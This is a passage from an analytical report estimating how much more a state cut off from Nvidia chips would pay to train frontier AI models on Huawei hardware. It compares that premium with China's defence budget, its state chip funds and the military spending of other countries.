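| Huawei 910C | 752 | $16,400 | 18% | 0.85 million | $18 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | $44,000 | 36% | 0.33 million | $17 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | $40,000 | 36% | 0.13 million | $6 million |

The run costs about twice as much on 910Bs as on H100s, and about the same on 910Cs. But relative to the B300, k is about 5 for the 910B and about 3 for the 910C.

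The least certain input is the share of time the chips are running. Across Cunningham's range of 40% to 75%, the 910B run costs between $26 million and $49 million, and its k is between about 4 and 8. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic also favors Huawei in this comparison. A laboratory with B300s could train in 8-bit and perhaps nearly halve its $6 million cost, which would nearly double k for both Huawei chips.

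The H100 figure is the easiest to check. H200s have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, and at IFP's median rental price for H200 servers, the run would cost about $22 million. That is reasonably close to the H100 figure, given that a rental price includes the cloud company's profit.

LongCat is strong evidence that training on this scale is possible without Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence about training at the frontier. Cunningham places the model level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and a run that needed more computation would have put more strain on the cluster.

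### How the premium has changed

Judged only by specified speed and price, there was no premium in 2022. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculate that Huawei's 910B and Nvidia's H100, both released that year, offered about the same arithmetic speed per dollar. The 910B had about 38% of the H100's speed at 36% of its price. They add that the 910B's slower memory and connections made it less useful in large clusters.

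This parity is weak evidence of what a cut-off state could achieve, because TSMC made the vast majority of 910Bs, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei got around American sanctions by ordering them through another company. The comparison was mostly between two chips from the same Taiwanese manufacturer, one made on an older process.

Nvidia has pulled ahead since then. The table shows how much more arithmetic per dollar its chips offer on paper, before accounting for differences in utilisation. The 2025 figure combines two IFP estimates, that an H200 offers 16% more arithmetic per dollar than a 910C and that a B300 cluster offers about 1.4 times as much as an H200 cluster.

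| Date | Chips compared | 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic | 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 and 910B | 1.0 | – |
| Late 2025 | B300 and 910C | 1.7 | – |
| 2026, with the 950DT at $20,000 | B300 and 950DT | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 2026, with the 950DT at $37,255 | B300 and 950DT | 4.2 | 6.3 |

Nvidia's progress explains only part of this. Huawei's newest chips also have less processing power than the 910C, and McGuire suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips in large numbers. The last row reflects the price of memory, which could fall again. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cites a report that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of a more advanced type of memory.

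The performance gap per chip is growing much faster than the gap per dollar. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times now. McGuire projects that the gap will rise from 5 times in late 2025 to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Both estimates count Nvidia's full speed in 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, Blablová and Rahman found a gap of only 3 times in 2025, down from about 10 times in 2018. Much of the apparent growth in Nvidia's lead will therefore help with training only if developers learn to train in 4-bit.

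A 17.5-fold gap between chips doesn't make k 17.5 either, because Nvidia's faster chips will presumably cost more. If Nvidia's 2027 chip costs four times as much as Huawei's, the gap per dollar will be 4.4. If it costs twice as much, the gap will be 8.8. Lower utilisation of Huawei's chips would widen the gap further.

The best-known forecast for 2027 is higher than most of these figures. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected that a state under export controls would pay nearly four times as much for training in 2024, five times as much in 2025 and about ten times as much by 2027. His calculation assumes that such a state never gets a better chip than Nvidia's A100 from 2020, while everyone else's computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years:

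k = 2^((year − 2020) ÷ 2.1)

For 2027 this gives 10, or 7 with Epoch AI's slower doubling time of two and a half years. Scharre presents the projection as an upper bound, and the assumption has already failed, since the 910C offers more than three times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as the A100 did. Some of the estimates for 2026 still come close to 10, but because of expensive memory and unreliable clusters. A holdout has a better chance of fixing those problems than of escaping Scharre's steady doubling.

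IFP's 20% premium for the B30A is at the opposite extreme because the chip is in effect half a B300 at about half the price. IFP's 50% premium for the older H200 depends on developers continuing to train in 8-bit. The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, and the H200 can't do 4-bit. A general move to 4-bit training would therefore raise the cost of training on H200s from about 1.5 times the cost on B300s to more than 4 times.

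### Price and cost are different things

All of these estimates use market prices, and Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin over production costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a $40,000 B300 costs $12,000 to make, and that Huawei sells its Ascend 950DT at its production cost of $20,000. If it takes nine Ascends to match one B300, k is 4.5 at market prices, but the nine Ascends cost 15 times as much to make as the B300.

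The 15 is better for comparing how much industrial effort each side puts into a given amount of AI. The 4.5 is better for a government comparing its own chips with Nvidia chips it might otherwise buy, because it would have to pay Nvidia's margin on those.

The price a Chinese laboratory pays for a chip can be lower or higher than the chip's cost to the country. It is lower if the state covers part of the cost of making the chip, as Blablová and Rahman think low yields require. Huawei may also be charging extra because its chips are scarce, which would raise the laboratory's bill but not the country's cost, since the profit stays in China. Most of the money spent on smuggled memory, however, leaves the country.

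The quotes from before the September increase work out at about $25,000 to $31,000 per Ascend, which may be closer to the underlying cost. At those prices, and with eight to ten Ascends per B300, k is 5 to 8 if a B300 costs $40,000, and 4 to 6 if it costs $53,000. A working figure of about 5 for 2026 seems reasonable, and if anything slightly low. k could be as low as 3 if Huawei's costs are near Epoch AI's original assumption, or as high as 9 if September's prices last. The usual guess of two to five is too optimistic for a holdout buying Huawei's newest chips today.

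## What would the premium come to in money?

If k is about 5, the working figure for Huawei's newest chips, a frontier training run costs roughly $4 billion more than it would on Nvidia's best. A data centre to rival the largest in America costs about $160 billion more. The extra cost therefore depends heavily on what the state wants. A government that wants one model as good as today's best, built with methods others have worked out, needs far less computation than a government that wants to do its own research and keep up with the leading companies.

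### The final training run

The final training run is the single large run that produces a released model. To estimate its cost, Epoch AI spreads the price of the hardware over its working life, counts the share that falls within the run, and adds the cost of energy. It estimates that the final run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), both in 2023 dollars. Spending on the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

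The costs of more recent runs are harder to estimate because the leading companies publish little about them. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. The record was still about ten times the cost of GPT-4, so no model in the data had clearly overtaken Grok 4. If the 2.4-fold trend has continued in unpublished runs, a record run at the end of 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion. A working figure of $1 billion is a compromise between the last known cost and that projection.

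Scaling up the earlier estimates for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 provides a check. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 times as much as LongCat. Multiplying the LongCat estimates by 50 gives $300 million on Nvidia's B300, $900 million on Huawei's 910C and $1.6 billion on the older 910B. A state with enough Huawei chips could repeat Grok 4's training for roughly $1 billion to $2 billion if a much larger cluster ran as reliably as Meituan's, which is an optimistic assumption.

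### A year of research computation

Most of the computation behind a model happens outside the final training run. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computation in 2024, of which about $0.5 billion, or 9.6%, went on final runs. The paper found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

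The percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of the final runs from model size and guesses about utilisation and rental prices. They are also shares of spending. The final run's share of computation is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

The best recent figure for a whole company comes from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. It spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The third-quarter rate is almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

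That total includes the cost of serving customers, which a state building a model doesn't have to pay. Epoch AI used press reports to split Anthropic's 2025 computing costs into $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving, so research took 60%. The same share of the 2026 rate would be $24 billion a year, but the split has probably changed. In 2025, serving cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving alone would have cost about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the entire computing bill. Anthropic must now be serving customers much more cheaply, but it's unclear by how much. If research takes between 40% and 60% of the total, it costs $16 billion to $24 billion a year.

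A working figure of $20 billion seems fair. OpenAI probably spends more, since its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But a shortage is inflating Anthropic's bill. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's third-quarter costs included about $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. A state with its own data centres would avoid that surcharge.

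### A leading campus

The first two figures cover only the hardware time that the work uses. A state that can't rent computing abroad has to buy the hardware and construct the buildings before it can train anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically has a capital cost of $44 billion: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as buildings, electrical equipment, cooling, construction labour and land. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

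The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its owners have been aiming for the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. That would take about 560,000 B300s, drawing about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling. Epoch AI estimates a cost of around $30 billion per gigawatt of total power (not just server power), so a site of that size would cost about $35 billion. Allowing for the higher estimates, $40 billion is a reasonable price for a leading campus today.

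The cost won't stay reasonable for long. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading system could cost $200 billion by 2030, based on a study of 500 systems in which performance had doubled every nine months, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. Construction has since gone faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. If cost rises in line with power, the cost of a campus would go from $40 billion to $200 billion in just under two years, by late 2028.

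The projection now looks too slow, but it could still prove right if a shortage of cash slows building. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at five of the largest American technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow to keep building at the same pace.

### The bill

The table multiplies each working figure by k. Amounts are in billions of dollars, with the extra cost over the best chips in brackets.

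| What the state buys | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 1 | 2 (+1) | 3 (+2) | 5 (+4) | 10 (+9) |
| A year of research computation | 20 | 40 (+20) | 60 (+40) | 100 (+80) | 200 (+180) |
| A leading campus, 2026 | 40 | 80 (+40) | 120 (+80) | 200 (+160) | 400 (+360) |
| A leading campus as projected for 2030 | 200 | 400 (+200) | 600 (+400) | 1,000 (+800) | 2,000 (+1,800) |

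The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same chips twice. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the hardware's life. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would use the whole site for about six weeks, and $20 billion of research would use more than two such sites for a full year.

A state can also spend less upfront by accepting slower training. Suppose it builds a $40 billion campus with chips for which k is 5. The campus does a fifth of the work of an American one at the same price, so the six-week run takes about seven months. The run still uses up $5 billion worth of hardware and electricity, but the state doesn't have to spend $200 billion at the start. This works well for a single model but badly for research, where people need the result of one experiment to design the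 next.

The campus rows are probably a little too high for Huawei's chips. The k of about 5 comes mainly from the price and number of chips, while the cost of buildings, cooling and electrical equipment depends on power. If hardware costs five times as much and everything else costs 2.5 times as much, in line with the 910C system's power use, the whole campus costs 4.2 times as much, and the $200 billion in the table falls to about $170 billion.

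American companies already spend on this scale. The biggest cloud and internet companies expected to put nearly $700 billion into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to Sacra. The extra $80 billion for a year of research at k = 5 is about $10 billion more than Anthropic's commitment for those twelve months.

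Private investors have so far been willing to pay for frontier computing. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on its growth. But American companies are buying the best chips available and expect to sell what they produce. The premium would buy a holdout no more computation than it would have had without the coalition's embargo, so an investor would have little reason to cover it.

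### Costs that k does not multiply

Worse chips don't raise researchers' pay or the price of land or most data. A licence for a newspaper archive costs the same whatever chips the developer uses. Data that a developer generates with its own models is an exception, because producing it takes computation. Land is such a small part of a data centre's cost that even a much larger site would hardly change the total.

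Staff costs matter much more. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computation and $120 million on staff and other costs, excluding the cost of serving customers. At k = 5, its total would rise from $303 million to $1,035 million, a factor of 3.4. The same calculation with Epoch AI's figures gives 3.3 for Anthropic and 3.1 for MiniMax. A government's whole AI budget would therefore slightly more than triple, although the extra dollars in the table would be the same.

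A state could also hire more researchers and give each of them less computation. Here a rough model of research helps. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If k is 5 and the computing budget stays the same, the state gets a fifth of the computation. Its progress falls less, by a factor of 5^0.45, or about 2. To make up the loss with people alone, it would need 3.7 times as much research labour. The cheapest way to make it up is to hire more people and spend somewhat more on chips, which in this model about doubles the cost of a given amount of progress.

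That is much better for the holdout than a factor of five, but the exponents are guesses, and nobody has tested them on a change this large. The model also depends on a state being able to find several times as many good researchers at the same salary. Using AI agents instead wouldn't avoid the premium, because the agents need chips too. Once researchers have settled on the size of the final run, adding more of them doesn't reduce the computation it needs.

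### What a follower can skip

If 90% of a leading company's research computation goes on finding out what works, a state that already knows what works should be able to skip much of it. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can learn by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training on the rival's output (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

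In the most favourable case, the follower needs only the final runs. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, these would account for about $2 billion of the pioneer's $20 billion. At k = 5, the follower would pay $10 billion for them, half the pioneer's total, and it would pay more than the pioneer only if k exceeded 10.

Real followers seem to save less than this. OpenAI spent about $10.40 in total on research computation for every dollar of final runs, Z.ai about $8.10 and MiniMax about $4.40. If these differences come entirely from copying, MiniMax needed 42% as much computation as a pioneer, and Z.ai 78%. MiniMax's saving would offset a k of about 2.4, and Z.ai's a k of 1.3. At k = 5, a programme equivalent to the $20 billion one would cost about $42 billion with MiniMax's saving and $78 billion with Z.ai's, compared with $100 billion without copying.

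Three companies are too few to establish how much followers save, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. Only MiniMax clearly fits the theory, and Anthropic has provided independent evidence that it copied, saying that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But MiniMax's high ratio depends largely on its video models. Without them, final runs fall to about 12% of its spending, close to Z.ai's share. The true figure is higher, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind the video models.

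The ratios may also be a poor guide to a state that deliberately copies existing models. MiniMax and Z.ai are commercial companies that do some of their research to set their products apart from their rivals'. A government programme that aimed only to reproduce a known model could run fewer experiments than they do. It would still need some, particularly to adapt methods developed on Nvidia's hardware to chips with less memory and slower connections.

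A pause by the leading companies would also limit the saving, because the follower could copy only what they had done before they stopped. To go further, it would have to pay for its own exploration at the full premium.

### A moving frontier and a frozen one

With costs rising as fast as they are, the frontier soon overtakes any fixed premium. If the cost of a leading run grows by a factor of g each year, it has risen k-fold after

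years = ln k ÷ ln g

Frontier training costs grow fivefold, matching k = 5, in 2.3 years if they double annually, 1.8 years at Epoch AI's 2.4-fold rate and 1.5 years if they triple. So in about two years, an American company will spend as much to train its newest model on the best chips as a holdout would spend to train today's model on Huawei's. At Epoch AI's rate, a k of 3 equals about fifteen months of growth, and a k of 10 a little over two and a half years.

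A holdout that wants to keep up has to pay for both the growth in training costs and the premium. Companies have repeatedly accepted fivefold cost increases, which makes the premium look less forbidding, but each increase bought them a better model. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, the $1 billion run will cost $5.8 billion after two years on the best chips and $29 billion at k = 5. The extra cost rises from $4 billion to $23 billion even though k hasn't changed. A state that can easily afford the premium this year may therefore be unable to afford it in 2029.

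Growth will probably slow before then. According to You, Anthropic's computing bill has been rising fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The two companies can outpace the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer do so, continued fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its AI investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion. That isn't feasible unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

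A pause would end the growth and leave the holdout with a fixed target. If its own chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, as AI chips generally have, the improvement would offset a k of 5 in about six years. The run would then cost what it costs today on Nvidia's best chips.

Better training methods could shorten that considerably. Suppose a well-equipped research community halves the computation needed for a given result every year. Together with improving chips, this would offset a k of 5 in about twenty months. A holdout relying on its own research would improve its methods more slowly, because it has less computation for experiments. At half the speed, which Greenblatt's equation implies for an unchanged budget, it would take a little over two and a half years for the cost of the $5 billion run to fall to $1 billion.

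## How does the bill compare with defence budgets and industrial funds?

China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or $277 billion, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). If k is 5, the extra cost is 1.4% of that budget for one final training run ($4 billion), 29% for a year of research computation ($80 billion), and 58% for a campus to rival America's largest ($160 billion). China could easily afford the premium on a single model, but matching a leading American company's research year after year would be one of its larger national expenses.

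### How much China spends on defence

China's official defence budget leaves out a good deal of its military spending. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute whose figures most analysts use, estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, compared with an official figure of about $247 billion. SIPRI adds the coast guard, the paramilitary People's Armed Police, payments to retired and demobilised soldiers, and some military research and construction. In 2019 these additions made up 448 billion of SIPRI's 1,660 billion yuan total, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China’s military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021). The total was therefore 1.37 times what it would have been without them, and the ratio was almost the same in 2025. If the ratio holds, China will spend about $375 billion in 2026.

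Even SIPRI's figure may be too low. It leaves out subsidies to state-owned arms companies because SIPRI couldn't find accurate data on them. A government that wanted to hide an AI programme could pay for it through similar subsidies.

Other estimates are close to SIPRI's. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and a Pentagon estimate that real spending may be 32% to 63% above the official budget. The $80 billion research premium is 32% of the official 2025 figure and 20% of the Pentagon's highest estimate, so the comparison doesn't depend much on which figure is right.

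A bigger problem with the comparison is that a government can't easily cut most of its defence budget. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) use the breakdown that China gave the United Nations in 2020: 29.6% for personnel, 33.2% for operations and training, and 37.2% for equipment. By 2024 the equipment share had risen to 42.4%, according to CSIS. If that share still applies, China will spend about $117 billion on equipment in 2026. The $80 billion premium would take more than two-thirds of that, so the armed forces would have to give up most of their new ships, aircraft and missiles to pay it.

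A government would find it easier to redirect budget growth than to cut existing programmes. China's 2026 defence budget is 125 billion yuan ($18 billion) larger than its 2025 spending. That increase would cover nearly all of the $20 billion research premium at k = 2, or four final runs at k = 5 with a little left over. Freeing $80 billion a year would take four years of 7% increases, with none of the extra money going to the armed forces.

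The largest item in the bill, a leading campus as projected for 2030, would cost $800 billion extra at k = 5. That is more than twice even China's official defence budget for 2030, if the budget keeps growing at 7% a year. The campus would last several years, but most of the cost would come at the start.

### Other money in the national budget

Beijing could pay the premium without taking money from the armed forces. The Chinese Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) puts general public spending by all levels of government at 28.7 trillion yuan in 2025. The $80 billion premium, about 550 billion yuan, is 1.9% of that. Borrowing the whole amount would have raised the 2025 deficit of 5.66 trillion yuan by about a tenth.

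The research premium at k = 5 is larger than the central government's entire planned science and technology budget for 2026, which is 426 billion yuan ($62 billion), 10% more than last year. That budget also has to cover basic research, national laboratories and the ministry's other science spending.

Special treasury bonds are a more plausible source. The finance ministry is issuing 1.3 trillion yuan of them in 2026, including 800 billion ($116 billion) for "major national strategies and security capacity-building in key areas". That description is broad enough to include AI chips. The research premium would take 69% of the 800 billion. In 2025 the same amount supported more than 1,400 projects, so many local governments would lose funding they expected.

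Beijing also uses the same bonds for less pressing purposes. In 2026 it is borrowing 450 billion yuan ($65 billion) to subsidise new factory equipment and help consumers trade in old cars and appliances. That is more than three times the research premium at k = 2 and about four-fifths of the $80 billion premium at k = 5. These subsidies are meant to support a weak economy, so a government could justify them even if it cared little about the equipment. Still, a state that can borrow $65 billion for this could probably find $80 billion for something it considered decisive.

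### The Big Fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is China's best-known source of state money for chips. Beijing raised 139 billion yuan for its first phase in 2014 and 204 billion for its second in 2019. The third, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), according to Fortune (2024). The three phases total 687 billion yuan, or about $100 billion at the 2026 exchange rate, which equals the full cost of one year of frontier research computation at k = 5.

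Much of the money didn't come directly from the national budget. According to TechNode (2024), the finance ministry is the largest of the third phase's 19 shareholders, with a 17.4% stake, or 60 billion yuan. China Development Bank's investment arm holds another 10.5%, and the other shareholders include state-owned banks and investment companies linked to local governments. In *China's Big Fund 3.0*, Lee describes the first phase as a move from plain state support towards acting more like a market investor.

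Each phase lasts much longer than the five-year gap between launches, so the phases overlap. By early 2026 the first phase was selling its holdings and the second was both buying and selling, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* reports that Beijing extended the term to 15 years for the third phase. Spread evenly over 15 years, the third phase's money comes to about $3.3 billion a year, less than the premium on one final training run at k = 5. The fund will presumably spend faster early on, since it has to buy shares before it can sell them. If it invested everything in five years, it would spend $10 billion a year.

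The first phase invested mainly in manufacturers, including SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory. In June 2026 a record buyout made the Big Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026). The third phase began with narrower targets, including a company that makes equipment for bonding chips together and a supplier of chip materials (DIGITIMES, *China's Big Fund*). By November 2026 it was turning to large factories and to buying up equipment makers.

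The fund's record is mixed. Corruption cases have brought down several executives since July 2022, and China Policy reports that a former president and a former general manager are still awaiting trial. Caixin (2024) presents the third phase partly as a reset after those investigations. The cases don't show how much money the fund lost, but they suggest that a crash programme would risk corruption too. Officials who had to spend $80 billion in one year would have less time to check where it went than the Big Fund's managers had with $100 billion over more than a decade.

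### Why an investment fund is a poor measure of willingness to pay

The Big Fund gets shares for its money and can sell them later. *China's Big Fund Plans USD421 Million Sell-Off in Chip Firms* (Wei, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the fund's first phase planned to sell more than 3 billion yuan ($422 million) of shares in two chip companies. One was the equipment maker Piotech, whose subsidiary had received the third phase's first investment two months earlier. The fund sold more shares in early 2026, according to Caixin's *China's 'Big Fund' Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026).

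The state can't recover a premium on training in this way. If a fund invests $10 billion in a factory and sells its stake for the same amount ten years later, the state loses only what it could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. If the state spends $10 billion on the extra cost of training runs, it has nothing to sell except perhaps access to the models, which it could have trained for less on better chips. The Big Fund is therefore larger than the amount Beijing has been willing to lose.

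The fund also pays for an earlier stage, helping to build the factories that make the chips, while the premium arises when someone buys those chips and trains a model on them. Better factories should reduce k, but a state relying on its own chips would have to pay for both stages, and money already invested in SMIC shares can't buy electricity or memory for a training run.

In January 2025 the third phase launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), the closest thing to public money for AI models themselves. The fund would cover the premium on two final training runs at k = 5, or about five weeks of the research premium. It is an investment fund too, so its managers presumably want to back companies that will make money.

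Newer funds are even smaller. The insurer China Life is setting up a $737 million chip fund (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). Chip companies have formed another worth $577 million (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). Shanghai has reportedly expanded its city fund to 6 billion yuan, or almost $900 million (TrendForce, 2026, *Shanghai IC Fund III Reportedly Expands 11-Fold to RMB 6B*). Together, the three funds would pay about half the premium on one final run.

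Grants and tax credits are a better comparison, because the state doesn't expect to get the money back. Beijing has considered giving them on a much larger scale:

- In December 2022 it was preparing a package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) over five years, mostly subsidies and tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *China readying $143 bil. package for its chip firms* (2022). That would be about $29 billion a year.
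- In December 2025 officials were discussing another 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion), according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025). Asianet Newsable adds that the money would be separate from the Big Fund.

The 2022 package would have covered the research premium at k = 2 for five years. The most generous version of the 2025 package would fall slightly short of covering one year at k = 5. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and there has been no public sign that Beijing adopted the second plan, so the reports are better evidence of what officials thought reasonable than of what they spent. The packages would also have gone to chip companies, although a subsidy that lowers the price of a Huawei chip reduces the bill for whoever trains on it.

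### Converting at purchasing power

Chinese wages and many Chinese prices are lower than American ones, so a dollar's worth of yuan buys more in China than a dollar does in the United States. Economists allow for this by converting at purchasing power parity (PPP), which compares what money buys in each country. CSIS reports that Fravel and colleagues, using separate rates for different kinds of military spending, estimate China's 2024 defence spending at about $471 billion, 1.4 times its value at market exchange rates. SIPRI finds that the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025 at market rates. Multiplying China's spending by 1.4 reduces that ratio to about 2.

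The $80 billion premium would take 24% of China's defence spending. Dividing it by $471 billion gives only 17%, but that calculation converts the budget at one rate and the bill at another. Huawei charges Chinese customers in yuan and the army pays its soldiers in yuan, so a bill of 550 billion yuan is the same share of the budget whatever rate is used to convert both into dollars.

If anything, the premium looks larger at purchasing power parity (PPP), which reflects what China would give up. If the armed forces lost 550 billion yuan of typical spending, they would lose soldiers, equipment and training worth about $112 billion at American prices.

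Adjusting for PPP reduces the parts of the bill based on American prices, mainly buildings and electrical equipment. For a leading campus at k = 5, these account for about $32 billion of the $170 billion total, allowing for buildings costing less than five times as much. If American prices for these are 1.4 times Chinese prices, the state saves $9 billion, or about 5%. The 1.4 is an average for military spending, and the figure for construction could well be higher, but even halving these costs would save less than a tenth of the total. Chips make up most of the bill, and their price already reflects what Chinese buyers pay. Foreign memory bought on the grey market costs the same in dollars whatever wages are in China.

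### Which other states could pay

The table applies the same premiums to other states, using SIPRI's figures for military spending in 2025. The last column uses national incomes calculated from SIPRI's figures for military spending as a share of GDP. SIPRI has no figure for North Korea, so the table includes Iran, another heavily sanctioned state, to give a sense of scale.

| State | Military spending, $ billion | One final run, k = 2 | One final run, k = 5 | Year of research, k = 2 | Year of research, k = 5 | Year of research, k = 5, share of GDP |
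|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 0.3% |
| China | 336 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Russia | 190 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 11% | 42% | 3.2% |
| India | 92 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 22% | 87% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 22% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 24% | 96% | 6.3% |
| France | 68 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 29% | 118% | 2.4% |
| Iran | 7 | 14% | 54% | 270% | 1,081% | 23% |
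| North Korea | no figure | – | – | – | – | – |

These percentages cover only the extra cost. A state that wasn't already paying for frontier AI would have to pay the full $100 billion for a year of research at k = 5. Even with the best chips, the same research would cost $20 billion, equal to 22% of Britain's military spending or 29% of France's.

Cost alone would not stop any of the first seven states from training one model, because the premium on a final run is at most 6% of their military spending, even at k = 5. A year of research at k = 5, however, would cost Russia about two-fifths of what it spends on its military during a major war, and the other middle-sized states roughly their entire military budgets. At k = 2, all of them could afford it, but with difficulty.

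Military budgets can also grow quickly when a government is frightened enough. Germany raised its military spending by 24% in 2025, an increase of about $22 billion, after changing its debt rules so it could borrow the money. That increase is more than the research premium at k = 2. President Trump has asked Congress for $1.54 trillion in defence spending for the 2027 financial year, according to CSIS, about $450 billion more than in 2026. Ukraine spends 40% of its GDP on its military, with a lot of foreign help. The percentages in the table therefore indicate how hard the choice would be, but they are a poor guide to a state's spending limit.

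The ranking also depends on what the premium is compared with. Russia looks richer than India in the table because it spends 7.5% of its GDP on its military, against India's 2.3%, but the premium would be a larger share of Russia's GDP than of India's. Saudi Arabia looks poorer than it is because its military budget doesn't include its sovereign wealth fund, which holds hundreds of billions of dollars.

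### Priced out by money or by chips

North Korea and Iran, which couldn't make the chips anyway, are the clearest cases of states that can't afford the premium. One final run at k = 5 would cost Iran more than half of its annual military spending, and North Korea is unlikely to be much better able to pay.

For Russia, India, Saudi Arabia, Britain and France, the first obstacle is getting chips. None of them has a factory that can make AI chips of the 7 nm class or better. They would have to buy from China, whose own companies are short of chips. A Russian government could easily find $5 billion for a training run and still be unable to get the chips for it.

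Russia's experience of sanctions gives some idea of what it would cost to buy better chips through middlemen instead. SIPRI reports that Russia has had to get advanced components from or through countries that haven't imposed sanctions, and that the new suppliers charge more. This hasn't stopped the war effort, and Russian military spending rose by 5.9% in 2025. But components for drones and missiles are small and varied, and a factory can often redesign a weapon around the parts it can get. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of matching chips, with servers and networks to connect them, which would be much harder to assemble this way.

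Britain and France would probably be inside the supply coalition or close to it. If Europe as a whole refused to join a pause, its position would be much stronger. Europe's NATO members spent $559 billion on their militaries in 2025, so $80 billion would be 14% of their combined spending. ASML's EUV machines come from the Netherlands, so a European holdout wouldn't be limited to DUV, although it would be short of chip factories at first. Such a holdout is very unlikely, because the coalition would hardly work without the Dutch.

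The table includes the United States only to show the scale of its budget, because American companies design the best chips and the US government would be more likely to enforce an embargo than to face one.

That leaves China as the only likely holdout that has both the money for a large premium and an industry to spend it on.

### Chip and computing subsidies in America and Europe

Western governments have also paid for domestic chip production without an embargo. The 2022 CHIPS Act provides about $53 billion for the American semiconductor industry, according to Fortune. American companies could already buy excellent chips from Taiwan, but Washington was paying mainly to have more of them made at home, where a war or blockade couldn't cut them off. The $53 billion is two and a half times the research premium at k = 2 and about two-thirds of the premium at k = 5, although Washington is spreading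 it over several years.

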